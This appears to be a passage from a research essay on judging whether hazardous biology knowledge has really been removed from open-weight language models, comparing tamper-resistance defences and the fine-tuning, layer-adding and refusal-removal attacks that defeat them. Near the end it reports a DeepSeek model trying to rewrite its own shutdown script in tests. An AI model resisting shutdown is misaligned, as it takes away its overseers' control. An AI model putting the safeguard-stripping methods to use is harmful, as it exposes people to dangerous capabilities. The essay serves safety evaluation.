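If mutual information can't guarantee a recovery time, a developer might try to control the attack's speed directly. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues did this through curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. For a loss of $\frac{1}{2}Lw^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, a gradient step of size $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1 - \eta L)w$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, each step halves the distance to the best value. If $L$ is 100 instead, each step multiplies $w$ by −49 and training diverges. To prevent this, the attacker has to use a step size below $2/L$, which slows progress in every direction with lower curvature.

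For well-behaved losses, the standard guarantee for the best method that uses only gradients reaches within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

$$k \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the solution. Raising the curvature a hundredfold multiplies this number by about ten.

Their method, SpecDef, raises curvature without changing what the model does. It picks a few weight matrices, multiplies their largest singular values (the most a matrix stretches its inputs) by a large number, and inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the stretching. They prove a lower bound on the curvature that grows with these singular values. They applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been unlearned with ELM. Without SpecDef, the ELM model passed 60% on WMDP biology after 20 to 120 training steps,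 depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, training broke the model within about 10 steps at all five learning rates. Before any attack, scores on general benchmarks changed by about a point at most.

SpecDef provides this protection without removing any of the model's knowledge. It blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about SpecDef can recover each original matrix by multiplying the stretched matrix by its cancelling layer.

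A developer might disguise the stretching to prevent this, so the paper proves a more general limit. Suppose the model has $n$ layers and their largest singular value is $M$. An attacker who adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers can spread out the stretching until no layer has a singular value above $M^{1/k}$. For $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 3$, the largest value drops to 100. The paper also proves that, under common assumptions about the network and its data, the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs is to change the weight matrices. The attack therefore works against every defence of that kind.

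When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested a single stretched layer with a multiplier of one million, training still broke down after the attacker added one layer. With two added layers, the model recovered its biology score in 100 steps, and with three it took 30. Undoing SpecDef throughout a model of 360 million weights took more computation. At a multiplier of ten million, the attacker had to make the protected model about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter an attacker with one small computer. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidental loss of safeguards and say the methods offer little protection against a well-funded attacker.

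A July 2026 companion paper by some of the same researchers, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, deals with curvature for particular kinds of data. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues say the guarantees in both earlier papers hold under specified assumptions about the attack. With such a certificate, a developer would know how long certain attacks must take, but the certificate would not cover an attacker who breaks the assumptions.

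*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines two seemingly opposite properties, flatness and high curvature. It trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning barely lowers the harmful loss. An attacker could easily overcome flatness alone by taking larger steps, so the method also increases the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, which makes large steps overshoot in high-curvature directions. Rescaling the weights can change both slopes and curvature without changing the outputs, so a guarantee based on these properties would have to hold for every rescaled version an attacker could reach.

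## Which test should take precedence

A developer whose model resists prompts but fails after one step of fine-tuning has conflicting test results and must still decide whether to release the model. Researchers have used four rules to resolve such conflicts, though they haven't always stated them as rules.

### Let the attacker's access decide

Prompt attacks are the deciding test for a model that users can reach only through a chat window, and attacks on the weights are the deciding test for one they can download. The embedding-space attack that broke circuit breakers on every request would then count against a downloadable model but not a hosted one.

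Qi and colleagues make the best case for this rule. An attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune them, prune them or change them in many other ways, and a developer who claims durable protection in general has to show that it holds against all of these. They would rather developers named a specific attacker and tested thoroughly against that one. They compare this to the burglary ratings of safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers nothing else, but a buyer knows what it means. TAR's weakness against LoRA is a security failure if the attacker's tools include LoRA, and a rating that left out such a common tool would be of little use.

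Narrow claims can still be worth making. Qi and colleagues would count a safeguard as progress if it survived harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users, even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

The comparison with safes has a weakness, however. A safe that holds for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. One success can also serve everyone, because the attacker can publish the altered weights. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss have appeared with the refusals removed. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that models altered in this way had almost no guardrails. The relevant resources are therefore those of the most capable person willing to share the result, which may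 be far greater than a typical user's.

Access can also change after the test. Someone may steal or leak a closed model's weights, which is one reason Che and colleagues give for testing closed models by tampering. The developer may also publish the weights, as Moonshot AI did with its model K3 on July 27, 2026. Forkast reports that users could then bypass the safeguards on the company's own service, which had been the only barrier to unrestricted use. Any verdict that relied on those safeguards was no longer valid after the release.

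Fine-tuning services, in which a company trains its model on a customer's data without handing over the weights, complicate the rule further. Thinking Machines sells such a service, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places fine-tuning services between chat access and open weights because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. But Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed model. Fine-tuning tests are therefore relevant to any closed model that customers can train.

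The access rule works best if developers apply it to the greatest access anyone is likely to gain while the model is in use. Even then, it can identify which failures are dangerous but not whether the model has lost any hazardous knowledge, because a hosted model could pass every relevant test and still retain all of it.

### Let the harshest test govern

This rule follows the safety-factor argument of Che and colleagues. Engineers may design a beam to hold 30 tonnes when it will carry only 10, and testers may likewise attack a model harder than they expect its users to. Che and colleagues' data gave the idea some support, since short fine-tuning attacks nearly always recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack.

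Attacks on a model can't be ranked on a single scale, as loads on a beam can, so a model that withstands a harsher attack may still fail a milder one. Of five defences, the refusal version of TAR did best after fine-tuning and worst before it. A developer who ran only the harsher fine-tuning test would have chosen the model that ordinary jailbreak prompts broke most easily.

OpenAI applied a version of the rule before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero. For biology, it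 then trained the model to use a web browser and to solve specialist problems, including WMDP questions and laboratory protocols with inserted errors. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for high risk. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

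The study estimates what an attacker could build, which is what developers need to know when deciding whether to release a model. It is much less informative about removal. Wallace and colleagues attribute the higher biology scores partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to new ability. Because the training included WMDP questions, a high WMDP score afterwards wouldn't show what the model had known before.

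A smaller comparison in the same paper is better evidence about removal. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without this reduction, and compared the two. The biology scores of gpt-oss were no lower than its general ability would predict, so halving the data had apparently removed little.

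A rule is no help in choosing between models if every model fails it. All 21 models tested by Hossain and colleagues became highly harmful under at least one attack. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. OpenAI avoided this problem by asking how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models already available. It gave only gpt-oss the extra training and so underestimated what attackers could do with the other models, which means its estimate of the added danger is more likely too high than too low.

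But comparing each new model with existing ones lets the baseline rise over time. If every release is allowed to exceed the best open model by two points, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the baseline by twenty points.

### Let the claim decide

"The model will not do this when asked", "no text prompt can make it do this" and "it does not contain the knowledge" are different claims. A sample of ordinary requests can support the first. The second covers every possible prompt, so one successful prompt refutes it, but no number of failed prompts proves it. The third is about the weights, and the best tests of it don't teach the model anything about the subject.

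Qi and colleagues urge researchers to be cautious about using words such as "forgetting" for methods that fail such tests.

Sorting the evidence by claim resolves many of the apparent contradictions. RR's low scores on plain questions support the first claim, and its recovery after one step of training counts against the third. The rule also excludes failures in which a model learns virology from the attacker's textbooks, because they don't show that it knew the subject beforehand. If the model answers correctly after a question is rephrased, and the new wording didn't supply the answer, the second and third claims are both false.

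*The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers a way to measure willingness and knowledge separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, multiply a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. They calculate this before and after removing the model's refusals, either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by editing the weights without training:

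$$\text{gap} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{after}} - (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. The product of accuracy and compliance is 0.035. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the product rises to 0.665. The gap of 0.63 shows that most of the apparent safety came from refusals. A model without the knowledge would score only about 0.24 after the same treatment, by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, so refusals concealed more dangerous capability in larger models.

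If the claim decides which test takes precedence, developers can influence the choice of test, because they choose their own claims. A developer can show that a model doesn't answer plain questions, call the method "unlearning", and leave readers to assume that the knowledge is gone. The rule also doesn't specify which claim is strong enough for release, and the third claim has no clear meaning for a tendency such as compliance.

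### Require a pass on every test

One rule requires a model to pass every test, because attackers choose whichever attack works. Several defences that did well on the tests their designers emphasised would have failed under this rule. RR failed under fine-tuning, the first TAR model failed when the question format changed, and SEAM failed after a simple edit to its activations.

A veto also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model really has lost the knowledge, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it. With ten tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

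$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%,$$

and with thirty tests it is about 79%. Real tests do give false alarms, as when optimised vectors force out an answer that the model never knew.

Passing the whole set isn't conclusive either, because testers can't try everything. Casper and colleagues list several ways of altering a model that researchers have not yet tested as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant training. These include merging it with another model, storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation) and training a second model on its outputs (distillation).

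The veto becomes more reliable if testers use it only for failures that the attack could not have caused. Recovery after training on unrelated text would then count against removal, but recovery after training on ten thousand biology papers would not, because the papers could have taught the model the knowledge again.

### The rules applied to three methods

The table applies the rules to attempts to remove biology knowledge. The filtered models are smaller than the Llama models used for RR and TAR, and testers treated them differently, so the verdicts are easier to compare than the margins.

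| Rule | RR | TAR | Filtered pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: prompts only | Pass | Pass, but barely usable | Pass, unless the prompt supplies the facts |
| Access: open weights | Fail | Pass for about 500 steps, then fail | Pass for up to 10,000 steps in one study, about 126 in another |
| Harshest test | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Claim: it does not answer when asked | Pass | Pass in the standard format | Pass |
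| Claim: no text can make it answer | Unproven | First version refuted, second unproven | Unproven |
| Claim: it does not contain the knowledge | Refuted | First version refuted, second probably refuted | Supported |
| Every test, any failure a veto | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Every test, but only attacks that supply no biology | Fail | Fail | Pass so far |

Whether RR passes depends on what access an attacker has. A company could reasonably use it on a hosted model, alongside other safeguards, but anyone who downloaded the same weights could recover the knowledge almost at once. Even its success against prompts is provisional, because adaptive prompts completely defeated circuit breakers when they were used to block harmful requests in general.

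TAR's verdict depends on how many steps the tester allows, and on whether a model that can hardly write fluently deserves a pass.

Filtering fails under the harshest test and under the unrestricted veto, because both count what the model learns from an attacker's biology training against it. It passes when the test is whether the model had the knowledge before that training. Both verdicts are right, since someone with good training material can make the filtered model dangerous, but the evidence still suggests that its developers kept most of the hazardous knowledge out.

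The rules are most useful together. A tester should start with the claim, because it determines which attacks count as evidence, and then use the access attackers will have to decide whether that claim is enough for the planned release. Among the attacks that remain, the worst result should take precedence. For example, one successful recovery after harmless fine-tuning is stronger evidence about whether a model contains biology knowledge than a thousand failed prompts. Long fine-tuning on biology texts is a better test than either of how much work an attacker would need to restore that knowledge in a released model.

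### Whether one test could certify removal

Certifying that an ability has been removed would require a test that every model with the ability fails and every model without it passes. No test used so far meets both conditions.

Consider a tester who draws 300 attacks at random from some large collection, and suppose that all of them fail. The tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for that collection is below about 1%, because

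$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Yet if the rate is 1%, an attacker who makes another 300 random attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed search therefore doesn't rule out that an equally persistent attacker would probably succeed. Real attackers are also unlikely to choose their attempts at random. They study the defence and change their methods, so even the 1% limit may not apply to them.

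Fine-tuning the model for longer doesn't solve this problem, because longer training can create an ability as well as recover one. A single training budget could separate the two only if every hidden ability returned before any missing one could be learned. The earlier cases show that this order can be reversed. The one-weight model had no information about the answer and learned the task in a single step, while the circuit-broken lock hid a nearly complete ability that fine-tuning mostly failed to recover. A budget large enough to recover that ability could easily teach the one-weight model its task, so no number of steps separates removal from suppression.

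Training on unrelated text avoids this problem, but a pass shows only that this text didn't bring the ability back.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes two kinds of mathematical guarantee from earlier research, but neither carries over to language models whose weights all learn from all the data, so such models still need testing. In the first, developers divide the training data among separate parts of a system so that they can retrain only the part trained on the unwanted material. The second relies on assumptions such as a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which make it possible to put a limit on how much any one example influenced the result. The paper also finds that suppression can score well on the usual unlearning measures while moving a model further from one retrained without the material.

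Developers could instead design a model so that specific knowledge is easy to remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores knowledge from particular sources in components called sinks, which the developer can switch off. On the paper's measures, the model with its Harry Potter sink off matched one retrained without the books. Given a prompt based on the first book's opening line, it still wrote coherent text but no longer mentioned Hogwarts. This is promising evidence of removal, though matching on a few measures isn't proof. A developer who published the weights would have to delete the sink first, since anyone could otherwise switch it back on.

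### What a narrower certificate could promise

A certificate modelled on the rating for safes would promise resistance, not removal. It might read as follows:

Experts with full access to the weights spent $10,000 on computing for each of six kinds of attack, with ten random seeds. They never raised the protected model's accuracy above 35% on biology questions that can't be answered with test-taking tricks. The same attacks brought the unprotected model to 65%. Before the attacks, the protected model kept at least 95% of its general ability.

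The figures are invented, but each condition guards against a mistake from the cases above. Using several seeds prevents one lucky run from deciding the result, testing the undefended model shows that the attacks work, and the last condition excludes a model that is safe only because it no longer works. The certificate should also be dated, since attacks improve.

Choosing the unit is harder for a model than for a safe. Casper and colleagues mention training steps, tokens, computing power and effort as possible measures, and these can rank the same attacks differently. Large numbers can also be falsely reassuring, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

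A rating from an independent laboratory would also be worth more than one from the defence's designers. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences that outside teams have examined held for only several hundred training steps. Steps and examples are different units, but the pattern fits what happened when Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR.

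A certificate could also cover the training data. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that the data never included a certain kind of material, without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs would currently take far too much computation for a large model. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the model was not trained on the material.

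### What developers report

Most developers of open-weight models have not published any tampering test. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported an evaluation under tampering. Casper and colleagues found no such evaluation for the image and video models they examined. They caution that developers may have done work they did not document.

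Earlier in 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern at three large developers. Meta said it had assessed weapons risks for its Llama models but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, apparently without trying to remove the model's safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

Before releasing its Inkling models in 2026, Thinking Machines fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It found no dangerous ability beyond that of other open models. The company concluded that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard for open weights. Its account describes training the models not to refuse, but not the extra training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The tests therefore seem to estimate what the models could already do, not what a well-funded attacker could add.

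ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, a model approved for the company's hosted service will need separate approval before its weights can be released. About a week earlier, an outside evaluation had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the hosting provider's filters on and in 40% with them off.

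The policy also contains something like a safety factor. The journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will release the weights of a model that matches or exceeds the leading models in a risk area only if it finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red line. DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the hosted service's guardrails. This is more realistic for an open model than testing with the guardrails on, but it leaves the model's own refusals in place, and 刘 does not mention fine-tuning attacks.

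There are still no shared standards. CFG points out that each developer uses its own judgement to decide whether to release weights. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance for businesses that use open-weight models. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes it as a list of the models' risks, with evaluations to measure them.

Which test to trust is already a practical question. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that if DeepSeek finds a model's remaining risk unacceptable, its options include removing the dangerous ability. To use that option safely, the company would need to check that it had removed the ability and not merely suppressed it. Testing the model without its hosted guardrails would not be enough to show this.
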